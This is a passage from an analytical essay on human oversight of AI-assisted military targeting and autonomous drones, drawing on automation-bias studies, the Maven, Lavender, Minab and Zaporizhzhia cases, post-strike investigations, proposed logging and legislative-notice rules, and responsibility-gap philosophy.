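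People have directed much larger swarms in field trials. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) cites a study of whether one person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds. Several trials were part of OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system in which an operator marks regions of interest on a tablet and the drones divide the search among themselves. When one command goes to many robots, the operator's effort grows more slowly than the number of robots.

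These trials are consistent with the queue arithmetic because directing a swarm is a different job from checking its targets. One command can send 100 drones to search a village, but if they find 100 possible targets, a person checking them still has to look 100 times. In *From One to Many* (2024), people also rated a task as harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions.

### Do people defer to the machine?

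Even reviewers with enough time may approve a bad recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then identified ten more aircraft from partly hidden images, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong, and described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

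People with the least AI background, measured as a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience, had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while greater knowledge makes them aware of its limits. The pattern supports this, but the effect is small, and the factors they measured explain only about 2% of the variation in switching. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because changing an answer after correct advice is sensible.

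In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could check the advice against the picture.

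| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the other students to accept a wrong recommendation. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background and practice scores. Military training may explain it, but the researchers do not claim to have proved this, because cadets differ from other students in many ways and the two surveys were three years apart.

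Kahn and colleagues read the last row as evidence that both groups often reject good advice. Their reading probably overstates distrust, because the number of trials suggests that the row includes people who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch.

Human supervisors can also cause deaths by rejecting correct information from a system. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode that identification under extreme stress.

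The cadet experiment is encouraging about people who approve each target, but less so about people with a veto. It tested whether respondents accepted a wrong recommendation, not whether they noticed a problem that the machine had failed to report. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to field software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more such errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct targets in a row may no longer be looking carefully when the farm lorry appears.

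### A thousand targets in a day

Operation Epic Fury began on 28 February 2026. In its first 24 hours, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. AI helped set this pace. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence data, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

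The 86-second figure is the average gap between targets, not the time anyone spent on each. At that pace, ten officers working in parallel could have spent more than 14 minutes on each target. Much of the work also took place before the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against these targets, as IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reported. If each target needed two hours of analysis, a thousand targets would occupy 250 people for a full working day, or about four people for two months.

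The campaign's later pace is a little more informative, because planners had probably used up much of their prepared list by then. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 targets, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. That averages one target about every three minutes in the first 13 days and every four and a half minutes in the next 16. These averages still do not show how many people reviewed each target or for how long.

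Early preparation also has a drawback, because a building that analysts checked a year ago may have changed use since. To judge the quality of review, an outsider would need to know who last checked each target, when, and how many proposals they rejected. An outsider cannot learn those facts from the tempo or from a disaster such as that day's strike on a school in Minab.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. He also said AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. Speeding up the clerical part of that work leaves more time for judgement, but analysts also notice inconsistencies while they compare pictures and reports by hand. Kahn and colleagues write that, before 2026, a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting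 cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. The smaller team may make fewer mistakes, but it also has far fewer people to notice them.

### Lavender

The most serious allegations about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. Israel had automated part of its search for targets before the war. Its former military chief, Aviv Kochavi, said that a system used in 2021 produced 100 targets in one day, up from 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these were proposed targets, not strikes.

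In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call used interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe a second system, Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war, and that an internal check found about one in ten identifications wrong. According to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, Lavender scored each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 for likely links to armed groups, and anyone above a threshold became a target.

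One source in the investigation, quoted by Longreads (2024), said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the person was male. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes an officer who told the investigation's reporters that the human reviewer contributed nothing beyond "a stamp of approval".

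The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account, telling the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. The IDF said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. Its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm.

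On one point, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF described its rules while the officers described what they said happened in practice. They do conflict directly on whether software identified suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by the Washington Post. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, which seems right.

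If the officers' account is accurate, what the check covered was a worse problem than how long it took. Confirming that a target is male can catch cases where the software mistook a woman for a militant, but not cases where it chose the wrong man. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. Reviewing everyone on the list for 20 minutes each would have taken about 12,300 hours, or a month for 50 analysts on eight-hour shifts, which is a large but feasible task for an army at war.

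If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, the most important human decision was where to set the threshold. Lowering it could add thousands of people to the list at once, while each analyst would see only individual names. Careful review might catch many errors, but someone other than the analysts would still have chosen the list's overall risk.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a similar effect in automated systems. When such a system fails, a human operator who had little control over it takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

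Longo warns that the nearest operator tends to get the blame unless an organisation decides in advance which roles are accountable for what. Operators can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt the system or disagree with it.

Suppose one operator supervises 50 drones and can veto their strikes. An alert about a civilian car appears, the operator does not react, and a drone strikes the car 20 seconds later. The log shows a warning and no response, so an inquiry may blame the operator. If the log also showed that six other alerts were open then, the inquiry would have reason to question whoever assigned one person to 50 drones.

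Operators do not always take the blame. The American inquiry cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, whereas prosecutors charged the safety driver, not Uber, after one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that targeting errors increasingly arise from a chain of human and machine errors that investigators cannot easily separate. On this view, blaming the operator alone is often factually wrong as well as unfair.

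### Making supervision work

Of the remedies, giving each operator fewer machines has the most predictable effect. If the operator in the fan-out example has five drones instead of ten, the share of time when two or more need attention at once falls from about 26% to 8%. But the army then needs twice as many operators, which removes part of the reason for buying autonomous drones. Commanders could limit the extra staff by assigning each operator fewer drones near a town and more over open sea.

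Training is promising, given the cadets' results, but a well-trained reviewer with 7.5 seconds may know which questions to ask and still not have time to answer them. Training should include long runs of correct recommendations with an occasional error, because that is closer to the real job than a test in which half the advice is wrong.

Software can force a pause by disabling the approve button for a set time. A two-minute minimum would raise the number of reviewers needed for 40 proposals a minute from 14 to 80. That delay would be too long for a ship's gun facing an incoming missile, and a bored reviewer can wait out the two minutes without examining the proposal. Reviewers would use the pause better if they had to identify the object themselves before seeing the software's answer, as respondents did in the aircraft experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most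 effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently.

Displaying uncertainty may help reviewers who know how to use it. The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told that it was still in testing (4.6%). The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The displayed number also has to be reliable, and a neural network's confidence score may not be. A plain statement such as "never tested in snow" may be more useful than a score of 0.97.

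An army could test any of these measures by secretly adding known errors to the queue, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from firing on them. If reviewers caught only 60 of 100, commanders would know that review was weak before a real error got through. They could then change the staffing or the screen and run the test again.

### Operators as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes a more thorough change, in which soldiers would treat opaque AI systems the way handlers treat military dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that people can use an AI system responsibly without understanding how it works internally, as long as they know it well enough to predict where it will fail.

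Handlers would therefore work with a system from training to repair. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it. In the field, an officer could order a strike, but the handler would have to judge whether using the system was lawful and could refuse to use it. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. Wood also makes the handler responsible for what the system does, just as a dog handler is responsible when the dog bites someone.

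The proposal has a clear advantage over assigning an operator to a finished product. An operator who has seen the software confuse pipes with rocket tubes 30 times in training is much more likely to question its label for the farm lorry. Wood argues for the proposal and outlines it, but reports no experiment. Armies could test it by comparing handlers with conventionally trained operators on the same difficult targets.

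Wood recognises that the analogy has limits. A frightened dog's mistake is confined to one place, but networked systems can spread an error across many weapons. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines, and Wood cites one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot. As a partial solution, Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating the drone that carries it as expendable.

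The proposal is harder to apply to systems that are deployed at scale and updated often. A handler's knowledge comes from long experience with one system, and each update could make part of that knowledge out of date. Rapid development cycles do not leave enough time to relearn the system's weaknesses. One handler could know the software shared by 1,000 drones very well, but could not watch 1,000 separate attacks.

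Holding the handler responsible is fair only if the handler has real control. A handler who helped train the system, supervises a few drones and can refuse a mission without punishment has much more control than most operators do now. But if an army calls someone a handler and gives them finished software and 50 drones, that person will take the blame for faults other people built into the system.

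## Finding out what happened after harm

Investigators have to establish what went wrong before anyone can fairly blame a handler, an operator or a manufacturer. Suppose one of the 50 drones sent to destroy armour between the river and the railway hits a farm lorry and explodes. The software may have mistaken the lorry for a tank, a staff officer may have entered the wrong coordinates for a corner of the search area, or an operator may have ignored an alert. The burnt lorry looks the same in each case, but a different person is at fault and the army has a different problem to fix. Even a compensation scheme that requires no proof of fault needs evidence that the drone belonged to the state that would pay.

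### The records an investigator needs

| Record | What it helps to establish | If the drone destroys itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, including the trained network | Whether testers approved this version, and which other drones share it | Survives at the base, if crews log every update |
| Sensor data: images, position, recognition scores | What the drone detected and how it classified it | Usually lost, unless the drone transmitted it |
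| Limits loaded: target types, area, time window | Whether the drone broke its limits or the limits were wrong | Survives on the planning computer |
| Operator actions | Whether a person saw a warning and could have acted on it | Survives at the control station |
| Messages | Who knew of a problem, and when | Survives if headquarters records its radio and chat traffic |
| Chain of approvals | Who authorised the weapon, the mission and the target | Survives at headquarters |

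When an autonomous weapon explodes, it tends to destroy the most important record for investigators, which is what its sensors detected in the last few seconds. The British board that examined the shootdown of a Tornado jet by a Patriot missile battery could draw on the battery crew's account, but a one-way drone has no crew. If a drone hits a lorry by mistake, investigators can run the same software on pictures of similar lorries, but this only shows that the software could have made the mistake.

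A drone that fails to explode is valuable evidence, although it may have carried different software from the drone that killed someone. The side that launched the attack holds almost all the other surviving evidence, while the side that was attacked has wreckage, witnesses and perhaps some video.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Ukrainian investigators had to find out what happened after a small Russian Molniya drone flew at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) is the fullest account, a New York Times report that relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team.

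The investigators give several reasons for thinking that no pilot guided the final approach. Wreckage from this attack and others in the city had cameras but no antennas, so a pilot could not have steered by radio. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The lack of radio control does not prove much alone, because some drones are piloted through a fibre-optic cable and others fly to preset coordinates.

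The onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin with unencrypted contents, is stronger evidence. Officials say it held terrain images, which let the drone navigate by landmarks, and code listing the kinds of object it had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks. A drone that only had to reach a set of coordinates would not need software that recognises propane tanks.

On this account, people chose to send the drone to a civilian petrol station, loaded the terrain images and decided which kinds of object it would attack. The drone chose only its exact aiming point once it was close. It is arguable whether that makes the weapon autonomous under the US directive's definitions, since the tanks at one named petrol station might count as a specific target group that an operator had selected.

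Reporters could check only part of this. Officials showed them debris from two drones that had not exploded. The reporters photographed the computer modules and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed the model. That establishes what hardware Russia used, but not what the hardware did on 6 July. The claims about the terrain images, the target code and the radio silence come only from Ukrainian officials.

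Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The published accounts also leave some doubt about whether the readable computer came from that drone or a similar one. No one can confirm the aiming point from the damage, because the drone hit a wall first. Kramer's sources say only that it was "most likely" heading for propane tanks.

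The conclusion is still plausible, partly because it fits earlier finds. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Ukrainian analysts reasoning similarly about the V2U, which also had an onboard computer and no equipment for an operator's link. They had also observed the V2U's behaviour in flight. But the evidence in both cases comes mainly from Ukraine.

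Wreckage is even less useful for finding out who ordered an attack. Ukrainian intelligence found another Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, after the West had restricted such exports. Nvidia says it cannot track each module through the resale market. If anyone recorded the names of the people who selected the petrol station, those records are in Russian files.

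### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States has most of the important records and has not published them. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reconstructs the causes from interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

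The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite images show that it had been walled off by 2017 and had brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military seven years later.

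Before the war, staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. According to the officials, some people at US Central Command relied on it too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

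On present evidence, AI played a limited part in the strike. Maven is a decision-support system, and a Tomahawk sent to a fixed location does not choose its target. Nobody has reported that software misidentified the school. The human error was years old, and people appear to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked. The West Point experiment did not test this form of automation bias.

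After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Minab may therefore not have been the only faulty entry.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission said American forces had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the mission also concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The White House and the State Department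 rejected the report.

The mission is not a court, and its findings do not settle whether any individual is criminally liable. Satellite images can establish that the building was recognisably a school. The evidence is weaker on recklessness, which depends on what people at Central Command knew, because the United States holds the messages and approvals that would show this. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply.

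Public accounts differ even on the timing. A picture caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) puts two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. A munitions specialist quoted in Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* thought several weapons had hit the school and compound at nearly the same time. Launch records would settle the question, which matters because a 40-minute gap might have given someone time to notice the first hit and stop the second.

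Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Iran school strike, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, Hegseth said of the inquiry's findings, "we'll share it when we have it". By autumn, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay it until after the elections at the earliest. As of early December, after the elections, the report does not appear to be public, and the Pentagon has not announced that it has disciplined anyone.

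### Kunduz and Kabul

The US military has investigated strikes that went wrong mainly through human error, with no AI involved. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Central Command's investigation found that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. The coordinates they received led to an open field, so they looked nearby for a building matching their target's description and settled on the hospital. They then passed its position to a headquarters that had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the position was the hospital's.

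The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. They did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative penalties, including reprimands and removal from command, and none faced criminal charges.

On 29 August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew and their commanders had watched an aid worker's car for about eight hours and believed the driver was preparing a bombing. The Pentagon defended the strike, then admitted the mistake a week after the New York Times published evidence against its account. The Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

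| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10 | More than 150 |
| Mistake | Took a hospital for a nearby building | Took an aid worker for a bomber | Took a school for part of a naval compound |
| Time until the military presented its findings | Under two months, with a redacted report after about seven | About two months | Nothing after nine months |
| Known penalties | 16 people, all administrative | None | None |

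Mild penalties for deadly mistakes therefore predate AI targeting, and it would be wrong to attribute the lack of penalties after Minab to Maven. The earlier inquiries did give the public an official explanation. They also helped change policy. After Kabul, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian deaths.

### Who investigates

American military commands usually investigate their own strikes. For the Minab strike, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command, which should make the inquiry more independent. But Central Command's head ordered the inquiry, and the Pentagon controls when outsiders can read the findings.

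An inquiry's terms can also limit what it finds. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Army investigators looked for the facts of the attack rather than for wrongdoing, and recommended no discipline, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has asked for an outside investigation. Still, the military can evidently explain a disaster while keeping the sensitive parts secret. The Army briefed bereaved families in person, and CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages.

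Civilian-harm offices collect and check reports of deaths from many strikes and look for repeated causes, so they are the most likely to notice a common fault. The Pentagon's 2022 plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for this work. Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that, in March 2025, officials told employees of a related Pentagon policy office that both their office and the centre would close. Hegseth never announced a formal decision on the proposed changes, but the money stopped, according to the inspector general's findings in Stars and Stripes (2026).

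The Los Angeles Times reports that staff across several teams was cut by roughly 90%, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and officials do not know whether it would have led to questions about the school.

The effect on later investigation is clearer. The inspector general noted that the military had stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) reported that the commander of the Iran war said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database could have supported that kind of checking. A later unreleased Pentagon report found that the centre had scrapped a records database while it developed an AI assistant to speed up its work, according to The Intercept's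 *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The assistant may help the remaining staff read faster, but it cannot replace missing records.

The inspector general found that the department no longer had the "personnel and capabilities" to meet its legal duties on civilian harm, as quoted in Crow and Warren's (2026) letter to Hegseth. Army Times (2026) reported that Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leadership at a hearing that it was breaking the law. The Pentagon is considering partly reversing the cuts, according to ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program, poll showed*.

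Outside monitors can work without the attacker's permission, as the UN mission did, but they can rarely establish more than the location, the weapon and the victims. Incident databases depend on what others have published. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in one such database, has an AI-generated summary stating that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to Kramer, people selected the station and the drone struck a wall.

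The OECD's entry and the articles in Meduza and The Insider all describe the same investigation that the New York Times reported. Counting them as separate confirmations would repeat the mistake of the Patriot operators who thought they had three independent reports of a missile. Databases are useful for finding cases, but a researcher has to check the original evidence before using a database to estimate how often autonomous weapons fail.

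### What secrecy protects

Militaries have good reasons to keep part of an investigation secret. If an army announced that its drones mistake pipes for rocket tubes, an enemy could put pipes beside a school. A full account of Minab might also reveal how the United States watches the Revolutionary Guard. Witnesses may speak more freely if their testimony stays confidential, so the US military separates confidential aviation safety investigations from those that can lead to punishment.

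These reasons justify redacting a report better than withholding it entirely. Central Command published its Kunduz report with parts blacked out. At Minab, the painted walls are visible in commercial images, so admitting that analysts missed them would tell Iran little. The Pentagon could publish who failed to pass on the 2019 warning, by role if not by name, without describing how its satellites work. Other units also need to know about a fault quickly, because they may have the same software or outdated database.

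The House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to send the final Minab report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. Negotiators had not agreed on a final bill by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Because the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, it could delay an almost finished report indefinitely under the House wording. A fixed date, with an interim report if the work is unfinished, would be harder to evade.

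### Logs and notice to legislatures

In a mandatory log for autonomous weapons, the records that exist before launch would cost little to keep. The ground station could store the limits set for the weapon, the name of the approving officer and a digital fingerprint of the software, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Investigators could then establish which version of the software was running even if the drone was destroyed.

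Saving the last sensor data is harder. A drone could send its position, its recognition scores and one compressed picture as it begins its dive. If this came to 50 kilobytes, a slow link of 100 kilobits per second would carry it in four seconds, and the records of 10,000 drones would fill only 500 megabytes. But jamming could block the message, and a drone without an antenna could not send it. A toughened memory chip might survive some explosions, but it adds cost and weight, and armies buy these drones because they are cheap and light.

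Ukraine was able to read the Jetson Orin, which shows the danger of storing such data unprotected. Public-key encryption reduces this danger because the drone carries only the key that encrypts its log, while the army keeps the decryption key at home. This does not protect the targeting software, because the drone must be able to decrypt that software to run it.

An army may be tempted to discard a log that it keeps itself, so an inspector general could hold a second copy, sealed until someone reports harm. Makers of self-driving cars already have to report certain crashes to a regulator, and a similar duty for weapons would need an outside recipient with clearance to read the reports.

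Legislatures are one possible recipient of reports about autonomous systems. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for offensive cyber weapons that can act without human approval of each engagement and might affect civilian infrastructure. A government would notify a legislative committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon. It would confirm that it had identified the responsible unit and commander and that someone had assessed proportionality, and it would describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable damage to others. The committee could later publish a redacted summary.

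A government could satisfy this requirement with an empty form, so the proposal lets legislators question the reviewers in closed session. Malik and colleagues argue that several people would find it hard to keep up a false account under repeated questioning. They acknowledge that they know of no study that directly tests this idea in secret oversight, and that legislators tend to avoid such laborious work.

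The law is a more immediate obstacle. Malik and colleagues compared six oversight bodies in the United States, Britain, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Laws that give a committee access to secrets often exclude particular operations still under way. Most countries would therefore have to amend their statutes first.

The same rule could cover armed drones, with one notice for each approved type of mission instead of thousands for individual launches. It would not have applied to the Minab strike, because people approved those targets. Even if it had, it would not have prevented the strike, because the notice would have described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

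Requiring the military to notify the committee after reported harm would have been more useful at Minab. Within 72 hours of a credible report of civilian deaths, the military would have to say whether its forces had fired and confirm that it had preserved the records. This requirement would apply whatever kind of software the military had used. It could have met that deadline, since some of its personnel knew on the first day whether its forces had fired.

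## Whether anyone is morally responsible

Investigators may recover every record of a strike and still find nobody who did anything wrong. Suppose a new one-way drone passes every test an army sets. In 20,000 trial flights, most of them simulated, it makes 20 wrongful engagements, a rate of 0.1%. The army's limit is 0.2%, which is its estimate of the rate for soldiers doing the same job. Officials approve a fleet of 10,000. Months later, a commander sends one drone after tanks on a road where reconnaissance has seen no civilians. The software mistakes a bus with luggage piled on its roof for an armoured carrier, and the drone strikes it, killing 14 passengers. The drone was running the approved software, the staff had set its limits correctly, and nobody had ignored a warning.

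Some philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame but no person can fairly be blamed.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended it to weapons. Together, their reasoning runs:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
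2. Nobody has that control or foresight over what a learning machine does in a particular case.
3. It makes no sense to blame a machine.
4. So it is not fair to blame anyone for a harm that a learning machine causes.
5. An army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. So armies should not use weapons that learn and choose their own targets.

In Matthias's account, a manufacturer passes control of a machine to its users by giving them a manual that describes how it will behave. A user who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can describe how a machine that keeps learning will behave. Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower that learn traffic patterns by trial and error and leave an executive stranded for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted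 this, and could not have ruled out such errors without stopping the lifts from learning.

The army locked the drone's software after testing, so this part of the argument does not apply to the bus case. But nobody can find a neural network's faults by reading it, so the engineers knew that the drone would sometimes fail but not when. Much of the dispute is about whether that much foresight is enough to blame them.

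Sparrow gives two reasons why someone must be responsible for deaths in war. First, an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Second, nobody can prosecute a war crime without identifying who committed it. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. His objection would therefore apply to a fleet if its wrongful strikes hardly ever had a culprit, but the bus case alone would not establish that.

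### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all.

Blaming the programmers is fair only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the drone sometimes attacks the wrong vehicle, the army took on that risk by using it. Sparrow adds that a system that learns may do things its designers neither wanted nor predicted, and compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. In the bus case, the warning is the better defence because the army knew the failure rate. The programmers would lose that defence if they had left pictures of loaded buses out of the training data to save a week.

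A commander who fires long-range artillery knows that a shell may land off target, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow concedes that an autonomous weapon may be comparable if its autonomy only makes it unpredictable. But Sparrow has in mind a more independent machine, with something like its own beliefs and values, which is influenced by its orders but not determined by them. The main example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The drone that hit the bus had no such reasons and only matched an image to a pattern, so by Sparrow's own account the artillery comparison applies to it.

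**The machine.** Sparrow argues that punishment requires a subject that can suffer in a way people find morally compelling. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would not spare a life. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the view that no machine could be a fit subject of punishment. This drone exploded, however, and nobody proposes to punish it.

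Sparrow compares future weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to take the blame. The comparison also suggests a reply, since people do blame adults for sending children to fight, even if the adults could not have predicted any particular killing.

### Does accepting a risk mean accepting the blame?

The commander knew that each launch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful engagement and launched anyway. People who knowingly take a risk are normally responsible for the result, so the commander seems to be morally responsible for a wrongful engagement.

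Defenders of the gap can reply that the commander may have been right to take the risk. If destroying the tanks mattered enough and every other method was more dangerous to civilians, the commander did nothing wrong, and nobody is to blame for the fourteen deaths.

Critics argue that when an autonomous system causes harm despite every reasonable precaution, no one is to blame, just as people call a bridge collapse an accident if the builders took every reasonable precaution. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version of this view by Simpson and Müller. They would accept some harms for which no one is to blame, provided that failures are as rare as is technologically feasible and that the risk is minimised for each individual as well as in total. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable. But engineers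 have standards of reasonable care for bridges, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that whether anyone can set similar standards for AI is the question in dispute. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons supports their argument because it sets no maximum failure rate.

The army estimates that soldiers would make 20 wrongful engagements where the drones would make 10. Suppose someone's carelessness caused five of the soldiers' mistakes but none of the drones'. Switching to drones would then halve the wrongful engagements and eliminate the blameworthy ones. However, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people have less incentive to prevent harm if they can legitimately avoid blame for it. An army could restore some of that incentive by holding testers and approving officials to the standard of care it expects of a soldier who fires.

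### Too many people to ask

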